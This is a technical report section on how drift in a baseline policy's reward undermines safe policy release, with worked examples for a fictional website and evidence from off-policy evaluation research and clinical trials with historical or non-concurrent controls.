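In a live test, the company could no longer treat the logged counts as exact. The first log contains only 391 conversions. If a new week had the same traffic and the new rule produced conversions at the old rate, the ratio would still fall below 90% by chance about 8% of the time. A rule that kept only 85% of conversions would pass about one time in five.

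Shekhar and Howard recommend testing the best rule online rather than launching it. The log doesn't record how likely the old system was to choose each floor, so they had to simulate those probabilities for part of the analysis. It also can't show how advertisers would respond, or how higher prices early in the day would affect budgets and bids later on. Simpler procedures based on the same log would have supported an immediate launch. Their criteria require online evidence before a launch, so no log alone could have justified one, though a less favourable log could have led them to hold or redesign the floor rule. The study has no live results to show whether this caution was necessary.

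## Allowing for drift in the baseline's performance

The release tests in the previous section assume that a policy will keep earning the reward it earned in the log. This assumption can fail even if the policy doesn't change, because its reward also depends on who arrives and the conditions it operates in. Drift is a change over time in the expected reward of an unchanged policy. It can make an old log misleading, however large the log is.

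### Why an unchanged policy earns a different reward

Zonlex's usual design could lose or gain clicks for several reasons:

- The mix of visitors changes. A larger share of phone users lowers the average even if phone and desktop users each click as often as before.
- The season changes, and people look for different things in December than in July.
- A competitor launches a better offer.
- A supplier alters software or an AI model that the page depends on.
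- The system's own actions change the visitors, as when frequent discounts teach customers to wait for the next one.

CLUCB can handle a change in the mix of visitors if it has the right click rate for each group. The other causes change the rates themselves, and a company's options for dealing with them depend on how the rates change over time.

| Type of change | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
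| Gradual | Visitors slowly tire of a design | An average over the log lags behind the present |
| Sudden jump | A supplier replaces a model overnight | A trend fitted across the jump is wrong on both sides of it |
| Self-caused | Discounts make customers wait | The baseline's log shows how rewards change under the baseline, but not under the new policy |

### Measured cases

*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) measured drift on the website of a large hotel and entertainment company. It applied importance weighting to about 300,000 logged episodes to produce hour-by-hour estimates of the click rate of one fixed policy for choosing promotions. The estimate fell from about 0.1 to almost zero within days. A test comparing the first 100,000 episodes with the next 60,000 gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻³³, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

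Faults in upstream software can cause sudden jumps in the baseline's performance. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, a routing error in August 2025 sent some requests for its AI model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

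Suppose a company's baseline policy sends customer questions to this model, and a misrouted request succeeds half as often as a normal one. Misrouting 0.8% of requests lowers the baseline's reward by 0.4%, and misrouting 16% lowers it by 8%, which uses up most of a 10% tolerance. The company's log would show the same policy version throughout. After the repair, an average that included the bad weeks would underestimate the baseline's performance, and an underestimate weakens the guarantee.

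Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Two other bugs overlapped with the routing error and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.

Claude Code had similar trouble in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three product changes that each affected a different part of the traffic while the underlying model stayed the same. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that Anthropic made one of these changes deliberately, lowering the default reasoning effort on March 4 to speed up responses after internal tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 after users complained.

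In medicine, a common accuracy measure can hide drift. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* took a model trained on emergency records from 2016 and 2017 and replayed the next six years of records. The model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen admitted patient above one who was not admitted, rose slightly from 0.860 to 0.875. But the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, with most of the deterioration between 2020 and 2022. The figure of 0.04 comes from the training years, so it probably understates the model's error on new data somewhat.

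*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* found the same pattern in a model of severe tooth loss fitted to a 2016 health survey. By 2024 its AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but it predicted 27% more cases than the survey recorded.

Unlike those two studies, *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* followed a model in live use. The model runs inside a hospital's record system and predicts deaths after surgery. Its AUROC fell by a modest but statistically significant amount. The patients also differed from those in the original data, so the fall may be due more to the mix of patients than to the passage of time.

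A safety test depends on the level of the baseline's reward, but AUROC measures only how well a model ranks cases. A company that uses a model to predict that reward should therefore compare predicted and actual totals for recent periods.

### How much history to use

Suppose Zonlex gets N = 1,000 visits a day, and the usual design's click rate is moving by b = 0.0002 a day, or about 7 percentage points a year. The company estimates today's rate by averaging the last w days. This estimate has two errors:

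- The sampling error has a standard deviation of σ/√(Nw), where σ is about 0.5 for a click rate near 0.50. It shrinks as the window gets longer.
- The average describes the middle of the window, so it is w/2 days out of date. The resulting error is bw/2, which grows with the window.

The mean squared error is therefore

(bw/2)² + σ²/(Nw),

and it is smallest at

w = (2σ²/(Nb²))^(1/3) = (0.5/0.00004)^(1/3) ≈ 23 days.

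The table gives errors in percentage points. The last column shows how often a standard 95% interval, which ignores the age of the data, would contain today's true rate.

| Window | Sampling error | Error from age | Combined error | Coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 95% |
| 23 days | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 89% |
| 90 days | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.92 | under 0.1% |
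| 365 days | 0.08 | 3.65 | 3.65 | 0% |

With a year of data, the interval extends only 0.16 points either way but its centre is 3.65 points off. More traffic over the same year would narrow the interval further around the same wrong value.

More traffic helps if the company also shortens the window, but less than it would without drift. With 100,000 visits a day, the best window is 5 days and the combined error falls by a factor of 4.6. Without drift, a hundred times as many visits would reduce the error by a factor of 10.

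The interval from the window with the smallest error misses the true rate 11% of the time, so that window isn't the best one for a safety test. Zonlex could use a single week, or keep a longer window and widen the interval by a bound on the bias. If the click rate is rising, the window's average understates the current rate, so a steadily improving baseline needs more care than a worsening one.

Fitting a straight line removes the lag if the trend is straight. At the end of the window, the line has twice the sampling error of an average over the same window. This error is 0.33 points over 90 days, slightly better than the best average, and 0.17 points over a year. But if the click rate rose for eleven months and then levelled off for the last 30 days, the one-year line would end about 0.5 points too high, three times its sampling error.

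### Why forecasts need a limit on change

A line can also extend beyond the last day of the log, which matters because a company wants to know what its baseline will earn after the release. Any such forecast requires an assumption about how fast the environment can change. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, point out that if the environment can change arbitrarily, a policy's next result could be anything between the worst and the best possible outcome, regardless of the past data.

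Suppose two companies have the same log up to today, with a click rate of 0.50. Tomorrow the rate stays at 0.50 for one company and drops to 0 for the other. Because their logs are identical, any forecasting method gives both companies the same interval, which must stretch from 0 to 0.50 to be right for both. If the rate at a third company with the same log could jump to 1, the interval must stretch from 0 to 1.

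One remedy is to limit how much the environment can change between episodes, where an episode is a series of decisions about the same person. Suppose that from one episode to the next, no expected reward changes by more than ε_R, and that for every action the probabilities of what happens next change by no more than ε_P in total. Chandak and colleagues prove that the performance of any policy then changes by at most

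L = γ R ε_P/(1 − γ)² + ε_R/(1 − γ)

per episode, where R is again the largest reward for one decision and γ the discount on later rewards.

With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and both limits at 0.01, the bound is

0.9 × 0.01/0.01 + 0.01/0.1 = 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0.

An episode's total reward lies between −10 and 10, so after 20 episodes the bound no longer excludes any value. With γ = 0.99, L is 100 and the total lies between −100 and 100, so this happens after only two episodes. The transition term dominates because a small change in where a customer ends up affects all the later rewards.

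Chandak and colleagues show that the bound can hold with equality, but their example sets γ to 0, which removes the transition term. A simple case also comes close to the bound at γ = 0.9. Suppose a satisfied customer brings in 1 per step and always stays satisfied, for a discounted total of 10. In the next episode, the customer brings in 0.99 per step while satisfied, but has a 0.5% chance at each step of turning permanently hostile and bringing in −1 per step from then on. Both changes are within the limits of 0.01, and the expected discounted total falls to 9.04.

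The problem is much milder when one decision doesn't affect the next, as on Zonlex's website. Then γ = 0, so only the reward term remains. If the click rate moves by at most 0.0002 a day, it can move by at most 0.6 percentage points in 30 days. The company can use that figure as a bias bound if it can justify the daily limit.

### How SPIN forecasts both policies

For series of decisions, Chandak and colleagues assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth curve over time, plus independent noise, instead of placing limits on the environment. The curve is a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as sine and cosine waves of different lengths, with unknown weights. If the only function is a constant, the curve is flat, which amounts to assuming no drift.

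Their method, SPIN, treats the baseline's future performance as unknown, just like the new policy's. It works as follows:

1. Split the log into two parts. Use one part to search for a promising new policy and the other to test it.
2. For each past episode in the test part, use importance weighting to estimate what the new policy would have earned. Do the same for the baseline.
3. Fit a curve to each of the two series of estimates by least squares.
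4. Extend both curves to the future episode of interest.
5. Put an interval around each forecast. To do this, take the gaps between the estimates and the fitted curve, flip the sign of each gap at random, add the gaps back to the curve and fit it again. Many repetitions show how much the forecast could vary by chance.
6. Release the new policy only if its lower forecast exceeds the baseline's upper forecast. Otherwise keep the baseline and collect more data.

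The procedure in step 5 is called the wild bootstrap. It suits this problem because it allows the noise to vary between episodes, as happens when different policies collected different parts of the log.

A forecast can lead to the opposite decision from an average. Suppose the usual design's click rate has risen by 0.005 a week over ten weeks, from 0.460 to 0.505, while the estimates for a new design have stayed at 0.500. The weekly estimates have standard errors of 0.004 for the usual design and 0.008 for the new one. The next table compares ten-week averages with straight-line forecasts for week 12.

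| | Usual design | New design | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten weeks | 0.480 to 0.485 | 0.495 to 0.505 | release |
| Forecast for week 12 | 0.509 to 0.521 | 0.488 to 0.512 | keep the usual design |

If the trend continues, releasing the new design would lose 0.015 clicks per visitor by week 12. The forecast intervals are about 2.5 times as wide as the intervals for the averages, because a small error in the slope grows as the line extends. A company that allows for a trend gets these wider intervals even if its baseline turns out to be stable.

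### What SPIN achieved in simulations

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests vary with the season. The baseline was nearly optimal at the start, and the permitted failure probability was 5%. They compared SPIN with a method that has a similar safety test but assumes no change, and with one that forecasts but has no safety test. A speed of 0 means nothing changes. A violation means the chosen policy did worse than the baseline, and the gain is the average improvement in reward over the baseline.

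| Speed of change | SPIN: violations | SPIN: gain | No change assumed: violations | No change assumed: gain | No safety test: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.62 | 0.0% | 0.85 | 9.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% | 0.28 | 19.8% | 0.12 | 37.6% |
| 2 | 6.4% | 0.21 | 15.3% | 0.07 | 40.2% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 0.18 | 11.9% | 0.07 | 38.6% |

The method that assumes no change did worst at the slowest speed tested above zero, with violations in 19.8% of cases. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast change makes the past estimates vary more, which widens the intervals, so the method keeps the baseline more often. Slow change leaves the intervals narrow, so the method releases policies that are about to become worse. A company therefore can't dismiss drift just because it is slow, although at some speed between 0 and 1 the effect must become negligible.

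SPIN's failure rate slightly exceeded the permitted 5% at the two higher speeds of change. Its intervals are proven to reach the right coverage only as the number of episodes grows without limit, and it reuses test data in later tests, which adds another small error. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, SPIN kept its failure rate near the target even though performance did not exactly follow the kind of curve it assumes. It also gained about as much as the unsafe method that assumes no change.

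The method does not cover sudden jumps, such as a robot being damaged or getting new sensors, or changes that the system's own actions cause. Like other methods that use importance weighting, it needs correctly recorded action probabilities and can't evaluate actions that the old policies never took. A company whose old system never experimented could still forecast its baseline this way, because every importance weight is then 1.

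### Sudden jumps

If performance is stable between jumps, a company can find the last jump in the log and use only the records after it. *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2021) gives a procedure for splitting a log this way. For each moment in the log, the procedure compares the average reward over the w rounds before with the average over the w rounds after. It marks the moment with the largest difference as a jump, removes the 2w rounds on either side from the search, and repeats until no difference exceeds a threshold.

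Hong and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every jump to within w rounds, with high probability, if the jumps are large enough and more than 4w rounds apart. Suppose Zonlex has a million logged visits and accepts a failure probability of 5%. To be sure of finding jumps of 5 percentage points, it needs a window of about 60,000 visits and more than 240,000 visits between jumps, or about eight months at 1,000 visits a day. For jumps of 10 points, two months between jumps is enough. These are worst-case figures, and the procedure may well find smaller or more frequent jumps.

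Hong and colleagues also tried a statistical model that can detect when an earlier state returns, such as a period when users are shopping instead of reading news. It performed better in their experiments, but they don't prove an error bound for it. Both versions assume that the system's actions don't cause the jumps, and neither predicts when the next jump will happen.

### Changes that the system causes

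*Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes passive change, which comes from outside the system, from active change, which the system's own actions cause. Hybrid change combines the two. The paper's example is a robot that does a job once a day. It earns a reward of 8 for walking and 10 for running, but running wears out the motors and lowers the reward for both from the next day on.

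Suppose each day of running reduces both rewards by 1%. On any given day, running still earns 25% more than walking would, so a method that attributes the wear to outside causes will always recommend running. By day 24, running earns less than 8, the daily reward of a robot that had always walked. Over 100 days, running earns a total of 634, which is 21% less than the 800 from walking.

If walking is the baseline, the company has to specify whether it means walking on the motors in their current worn state or walking from the start. A robot that has always run beats walking on the same worn motors every day. From day 71, however, it has lost more than 10% of what it would have earned by walking from the start. The condition in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, described in the previous section, counts this loss because it starts both policies from the same original situation.

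OPEN, the method in the 2023 paper, assumes that rewards may change but that the way they change is fixed. The evaluated policy's performance today, together with the policy that runs today, must be enough to predict the evaluated policy's expected performance tomorrow. OPEN uses importance weighting twice. The first weight estimates what the new policy would have earned in each past episode. The second corrects for the effect that running a different policy had on rewards between episodes. Without the second weight, a log from a robot that mostly ran would make walking appear to cause the motor wear that running caused.

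OPEN then fits a rule that predicts each episode's performance from the one before. The inputs are noisy estimates, which biases an ordinary fit towards zero. If the noise is as large as the performance itself in mean square, a true factor of 0.99 comes out as about 0.5, and the rule would predict that performance halves every day. OPEN therefore first smooths each estimate by predicting it from the previous one, whose value is uncorrelated with the new estimate's noise.

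Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN on four simulated problems: the robot, a car whose motor wears out, diabetes treatment and the dispatch of air ambulances. Standard importance weighting, which ignores change, became more biased as change got faster. A forecasting method for passive change did better, and OPEN did better still, even on the diabetes problem, where all the change was passive. When change was fast, though, OPEN's forecasts sometimes varied so much that their overall error was high. The paper proves that the fitted rule converges to the right one with unlimited data if the relationships are linear. But a safety test needs an interval that is valid for the finite data the company has.

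### Using old data only for predictions

A company with a few recent records can make predictions from its old data and use the recent records to correct them. Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) develop such a method in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*. It resembles Ji and colleagues' use of surrogate rewards, but is designed for rewards that change between periods and stay constant within each one.

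Suppose last quarter's data predict click rates of 0.3 for phone users and 0.7 for desktop users, but both rates have since fallen by a fifth. The predictions average 0.50 and recent clicks average 0.10 less, so the corrected estimate is 0.40, which is right. Before making this correction, Liu and colleagues also use the recent records to rescale the old predictions, here by a factor of 0.8. The rescaling causes a small bias that disappears as the number of recent records grows.

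As with surrogate rewards, the gain depends on how well the predictions match actual rewards. In this example the predictions explain only about 11% of the variance in clicks, so the interval is about 5% narrower than one computed from the recent clicks alone. The method helps more when rewards are less random.

Liu and colleagues tested the new method on MovieLens film ratings, divided into 24 periods of 60 days. The reward was a user's average rating for a genre in that period, which varies much less than single clicks do. When a sliding window included even one old period, its 95% intervals fell short of the desired coverage. The new method's intervals reached that coverage and were the narrowest of those that did. Using the method requires knowing when one period ends and the next begins, and having at least some data from the current period.

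### Using the calendar

There are no data from a future period, but some of its features may have occurred before. Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, use repeating patterns such as weekdays, seasons and holidays. Suppose the usual design's click rate is 0.50 on weekdays and 0.40 at weekends. The overall average of 0.47 is too high for next Saturday. Their estimator, OPFV, uses only the weekend records and gives each a weight of 7/2 to make up for the weekdays it leaves out, so it correctly estimates 0.40.

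A prediction model handles changes that the calendar doesn't explain, such as a decline from one month to the next. Shimizu and colleagues prove that the remaining bias comes only from the part of these changes that the model gets wrong. Dividing time more finely reduces this bias but leaves fewer records in each category. The log must also include the relevant category, so a company with data only from January to June can't use this method to learn about December.

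In simulations with eight seasons, OPFV estimated the next year's performance more accurately than methods that fit a trend or ignore change. When seasons explained a fifth or less of the reward pattern, it did about as well as the other methods.

Shimizu and colleagues also used the idea to choose policies for a video app, training on data from one month and testing on the next. They measured value as the share of a video that users watch, which can exceed 1 because of replays. Their method reached an average value of 1.67, compared with 1.39 for a trend-based method and 1.02 for ordinary importance weighting. Standard deviations over the ten runs were about 0.6 to 0.7, so their method's lead is only about one standard error over the trend-based method and more than two over importance weighting. A simple prediction model that ignored change reached 1.48, so these data are weak evidence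 that modelling time improved the choice of policy.

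## Measuring the baseline alongside the new policy

Correcting for drift requires recent records of the baseline, and a conservative algorithm produces fewer of them the longer it runs. CLUCB plays the baseline in only a finite number of rounds, and in simulations by Kazerouni and colleagues it did so mainly at the start. After that it may never play the baseline again, yet its safety test still uses the baseline's expected reward in every round.

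Suppose Zonlex's algorithm last shows the usual design in March, when that design has a click rate of 0.50 and a new design has 0.52. By September, the usual design would get 0.62 and the new one gets 0.54. The safety test still compares 0.54 with 90% of 0.50, so the new design passes easily, even though its click rate is now 13% lower than the usual design's would be.

### Why the remaining baseline rounds mislead

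The algorithm still plays the baseline in some rounds, but the safety test chooses them, so they are not a fair sample of the traffic. Suppose the test shows the usual page, which is the baseline, to 200,000 of a million visitors, and 3% of them click on it. The other 800,000 see new pages, but 5.5% of them would have clicked on the usual page. The baseline's recorded click rate is then 3%, although its true average over all visitors is 5%.

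The timing of the rounds causes a similar error. Suppose a new design is identical to the usual one, and both have a click rate of 0.40 in spring and 0.60 in autumn. Traffic is equal in the two seasons, but the usual design gets 80% of it in spring and 20% in autumn. The usual design then averages 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.44, while the new one averages 0.56. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* warns of this error in medical trials that change the share of patients in each group over time. The same error can occur with a conservative algorithm, because it changes the shares continually.

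Importance weighting can't correct such a log because CLUCB chooses without randomness, so many visitors had no chance of seeing the usual page. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) excludes logs produced by UCB-style algorithms from its methods for this reason.

### What a concurrent control costs

A concurrent control solves both problems. The system randomly assigns a share of current traffic to the baseline policy before it runs the safety test, so neither the visitor's features nor the state of the budget can affect who is in the control.

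With a million visits a day, a share of 5% and a click rate of 5%, the control gets 50,000 visits and about 2,500 clicks a day. At 95% confidence, the error after one day is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/50,000) ≈ 0.0019,

or 3.8% of the click rate. After seven days it is 1.4%. If the new policy is 4% better than the baseline, the control costs 4% of the reward on 5% of the traffic, or about 0.2% overall. That is 100 clicks a day out of about 52,000.

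| Control share | Error after 1 day | Error after 7 days | Error after 28 days | Reward forgone if the new policy is 4% better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.5% | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.04% |
| 5% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The cost of a control is proportional to its size, but the error shrinks only with the square root of its size. A 1% control run for a month gives about the same precision as a 5% control run for a week. If the baseline can drift a lot within a month, the larger control is worth the money.

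The control also limits how precisely the company can compare the two policies. After one day, the new policy's click rate is accurate to about 0.9% because it comes from 950,000 visits. But the difference between the policies is accurate only to 3.9% of the baseline's rate, which is about as precise as the control's rate alone.

Small sites must give up more reward to measure the baseline with the same accuracy. With 10,000 visits a day, a 5% control is accurate only to 14% after a week, which is too imprecise to enforce a tolerance of 10%. A 20% control would be accurate to 3.6% after four weeks, but it would give up 0.8% of reward if the new policy is 4% better.

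A permanent control also removes CLUCB's constant bound on added regret, which holds only because the algorithm eventually stops playing the baseline. With a 5% control, the loss keeps growing in proportion to the traffic for as long as the new policy is better. A company can't avoid this by ending the control after a while, because the baseline's reward may change the next day. If the baseline is the better policy, though, the control reduces the loss. Control visits also add to the budget, as all baseline rounds do, by about 250 clicks a day in this example with a 10% tolerance.

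The company should assign people, rather than single visits, to the control so that nobody switches between the two policies. Repeated visits by the same person then widen the interval, as the second section explained, so the errors in the table are too small.

### When the two groups affect each other

A concurrent control measures the baseline correctly only if the new policy doesn't affect the control group's results. It can affect them when the two groups share stock, as in the following example.

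A shop has 1,000 units to sell and 10,000 visitors each day. On the usual page, 10% of visitors buy, so the stock runs out just as the day ends. On a new page, 20% buy while stock lasts. The shop sends 95% of visitors to the new page, and the stock runs out after about 5,100 visitors.

| | Usual page for everyone | Control, shared stock | New page, shared stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
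| Units sold | 1,000 | 26 | 974 |
| Share of visitors who buy | 10% | 5.1% | 10.3% |

The new page appears to be twice as good as the usual one, although the shop sells 1,000 units with either page. The control underestimates the baseline by almost half, and more traffic would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error.

The shop can fix this by reserving 5% of the stock for the control. The control then sells 50 units to 500 visitors, which is the correct 10%, and the new page sells 950 units to 9,500 visitors, also 10%. An advertising platform can divide each advertiser's budget between the groups in the same way.

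Keeping users from being affected by both policies is harder. Customers may tell each other about discounts, or one customer may use two devices that the system treats as two people. Assigning whole regions to the control reduces this overlap, but the result then depends on a few regions instead of thousands of individuals. With a single control region, the company can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the policy or the region.

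Waudby-Smith and colleagues state the underlying condition formally. Visitors and rewards may depend on which visitors came earlier, but not on the actions the system took for those earlier visitors. If the condition fails, their intervals still cover the baseline's expected reward given everything the system has done so far, but they no longer show what the baseline would have earned if it had run all along. In the shop, the control correctly measures how the usual page sells while a more aggressive page uses up the same stock, but the company promised a comparison with how the usual page would have sold on its own.

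### Old controls in medicine

Medical researchers have long debated whether they can run trials with fewer patients and less money by comparing people who receive a new treatment with earlier patients instead of a randomised control group. Their evidence bears directly on whether a company can rely on its log as a baseline.

In the best-known study, Sacks, Chalmers and Smith (1982) compared trials that used randomised controls with trials of the same treatments that used historical controls. Altman and colleagues report that historical controls consistently tended to make treatments look better. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* attributes this to worse outcomes in the historical control groups, and adds that statistical correction did not seem to remove the bias. A company would make the equivalent error by underestimating its baseline, which is the direction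 of error that weakens the guarantee.

Later studies were less negative. *Virtual controls* cites a review of 99 studies on five clinical topics, in which observational studies and randomised trials gave very similar results on average. But that review covered case-control and cohort studies, which often compare patients from the same period, so it is weaker evidence about historical controls.

One source of bias is that the groups contain different kinds of patients. *Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials* (1983) examined 145 papers on heart attack treatments. At least one characteristic that predicts outcomes differed significantly between the groups in 14% of studies with blinded randomisation and in 58% of studies with non-randomised controls.

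Old records can still help check a current control. In *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, Peto, Pike and colleagues (1976) suggest comparing a trial's control group with earlier patients. If the control group did much worse than expected, an apparent benefit of the new treatment is probably due to chance. They also accept historical controls when the effect is enormous, as when a treatment cures almost everyone who would have died, but few changes to a web page have effects that large.

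Non-inferiority trials resemble the conservative constraint more closely. They test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an established one, usually without giving anyone a placebo. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) is the US drug regulator's guidance on when companies may use this design. To choose the permitted difference, researchers need to know how much better the established drug is than a placebo, which they take from old trials. The constancy assumption is that this advantage has not changed.

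Suppose an established drug once raised the recovery rate from 50% to 60%. Researchers accept a new drug that is up to 5 points worse, because it would keep at least half the benefit. Better general care has since raised the recovery rate without any drug to 58%, while the established drug still achieves 60%. A new drug with a rate of 55% now passes the test although it is worse than no drug. *A General Framework for Designing and Evaluating Active-Controlled Trials with Non-Inferiority Objectives* (2025) lists advances in other care among the possible causes of such a failure, along with changes in the disease, the diagnostic criteria, the outcomes measured and the dose.

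Treating the baseline as known requires a stronger assumption than the constancy assumption in non-inferiority trials. Such a trial measures the established drug again in current patients and relies on past data only for the drug's advantage over a placebo. A company that relies on its log uses past data for the baseline's entire reward, so any change in the general click rate makes its estimate wrong.

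### How much old controls distort a trial

Platform trials, which compare several treatments with one shared control group and let new treatments join partway through, provide more precise figures. For a treatment that joins late, patients who entered the control group before it joined are non-concurrent controls. They resemble a company's early baseline rounds, which come from the same system and logging as the later rounds. Records from before the launch are more like historical controls.

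Lee and Wason (2020), in *Including non-concurrent control patients in the analysis of platform trials*, simulated trials with 550 control patients in which a second treatment joined after a quarter, half or three quarters of them had enrolled. They gave outcomes an upward trend of up to 8% of a standard deviation, as a steady rise or a single step when the new treatment joined. The next table shows the largest bias they found with the 8% trend, in standard deviations. For comparison, the trials were meant to detect a treatment effect of 0.15 standard deviations.

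| Analysis | Steady rise | Single step |
|---|---|---|
| All controls, no adjustment | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| All controls, adjusted for a straight-line trend | 0.001 | 0.031 |
| All controls, adjusted for the stage of the trial | 0 | 0 |
| Concurrent controls only | 0 | 0 |

The worst figure is easy to reproduce. If three quarters of the controls are old and their average outcome is 0.08 lower than that of the current controls, the average of all controls is 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.06 too low. A useless treatment then appears to have 40% of the effect the researchers hoped for. With 550 patients on the new treatment, this bias is about as large as the standard error and raises the chance of wrongly declaring the treatment effective from 5% to about 26%.

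Lee and Wason found that false positives exceeded the permitted rate unless the trend was below about 0.5% of a standard deviation. When the trend was small, however, using all controls gave a more accurate estimate of the effect on average, because the extra patients reduced random error by more than they added bias. The choice of window in the previous section involves the same trade-off, and a safety test again needs the stricter standard.

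### When statistical adjustment works

Adjusting for the stage of the trial works by using another treatment as a bridge. Bofill Roig, Krotka and colleagues (2022), in *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls*, show that it estimates the control group's current outcome as

(1 − ρ) × current controls + ρ × [old controls + (bridge now − bridge then)],

where each term is an average outcome and the weight ρ (unrelated to the correlations in earlier sections) depends on the group sizes.

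Suppose the usual design had a click rate of 0.50 in March. Design A has run ever since, and its click rate has fallen from 0.55 to 0.45. The bridge estimate of the usual design's current rate is then 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. If the rate in a small current control is 0.41 and ρ is 0.25, the combined estimate is 0.4075.

Bofill Roig and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased whatever the shape of the trend, as long as the trend adds the same amount to every treatment's outcome. If the control and bridge groups in both periods are all the same size, ρ is 0.25 and the variance of the estimated control outcome falls by 25%. Unlimited old data could reduce the variance by at most 50%, because the current data on the bridge would still be limited.

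The adjustment can bias the estimate if the trends differ. Suppose visitors have tired of design A but the usual design is still at 0.50. The bridge still gives 0.40, so the combined estimate is 0.475, 5% too low. In Bofill Roig and colleagues' simulations, unequal trends raised the false positive rate from the permitted 2.5% to more than 5%, and to more than 10% in one setting with yes-or-no outcomes. Giving the bridge its own trend in the model restored the correct rate but removed the benefit of the old controls.

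Trends can also be equal on one scale and unequal on another. If all designs lose a fifth of their clicks, a design with a click rate of 0.60 falls by 0.12, while the usual design falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The bridge would subtract 0.12 from 0.50 and estimate the usual design's rate as 0.38. A company using the bridge would have to know whether drift changes all click rates by the same amount or by the same proportion.

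Krotka, Posch and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials*, extended these simulations to trials with up to ten treatments. Adjusting for each period between arrivals or departures of treatments kept false positives at the permitted rate for every trend shape they tried, as long as all groups had the same trend. This adjustment improved on using concurrent controls alone only if successive treatments overlapped, since otherwise nothing connects one period to the next. Fitting smooth curves to the trend instead raised statistical power by about 3 percentage points without overlap, but produced too many false positives when the trend jumped suddenly. None of the methods fully corrected for trends that differed between groups.

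Regulators remain cautious about non-concurrent controls. In *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, Bofill Roig, Burgwinkel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 37 guidelines from European and US regulators on these and other external controls. In 30 of them, regulators raised the concern that the groups might not be comparable, and in 12 they accepted such controls for rare diseases, where there are too few patients for a full control group.

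That exception rarely applies to a large website, where a control costs a fraction of a percent of revenue and doesn't deny anyone a cure. It may apply to a company that makes only a few hundred decisions a year. Selection is also less of a problem for a website than for a hospital, because a website's log can include every visitor, whereas doctors decide which patients enter a study. In these respects, the medical evidence makes logs look less reliable than a website's are.

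It is too optimistic in another respect. A shift of 0.5% of a standard deviation is a twelfth of the standard error in Lee and Wason's trial with 550 patients per group, but about three standard errors in a week of control data (350,000 visits) from the large website. At a click rate of 5%, the shift is a 2% change in that rate, and few companies could rule out a change of that size over several months. A company's policy also keeps changing after the first comparison, while a trial tests a fixed treatment and then ends.

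### Checking every day without constant false alarms

A company with a control group will look at its results every day, but ordinary confidence intervals are designed for a single check. If the company recomputes a 95% interval at ten equally spaced times, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%, and this chance rises with further checks.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that all contain the true value, at every sample size, with probability at least 1 − δ. The company can check it as often as it likes and stop at any moment. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, construct one by imagining a gambler who bets against a proposed value:

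1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each visit, bets that the click rate differs from the proposed value.
2. The odds are fair if the proposed value is right, so the gambler can't expect to gain.
3. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ.
4. The confidence sequence therefore drops every proposed value against which the gambler's wealth has reached 1/δ.

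Karampatziakis and colleagues use this for "gated deployment", in which a company keeps running the old policy while it estimates the new one's advantage from the log, and releases the new policy once the lower limit of the advantage is above zero. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the new policy was right about 17 percentage points more often, and the method established that it was better after 657 logged decisions, all from the old policy. An A/B test checked in the same way needed 440 decisions, but the new policy made half of them before it had been shown to be better.

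Waudby-Smith and colleagues extend the method to logs from a policy that changes as it learns and to rewards whose distribution changes over time. *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (2026) builds on their sequences. A simple version of the gambler is enough for drift in a baseline with a concurrent control.

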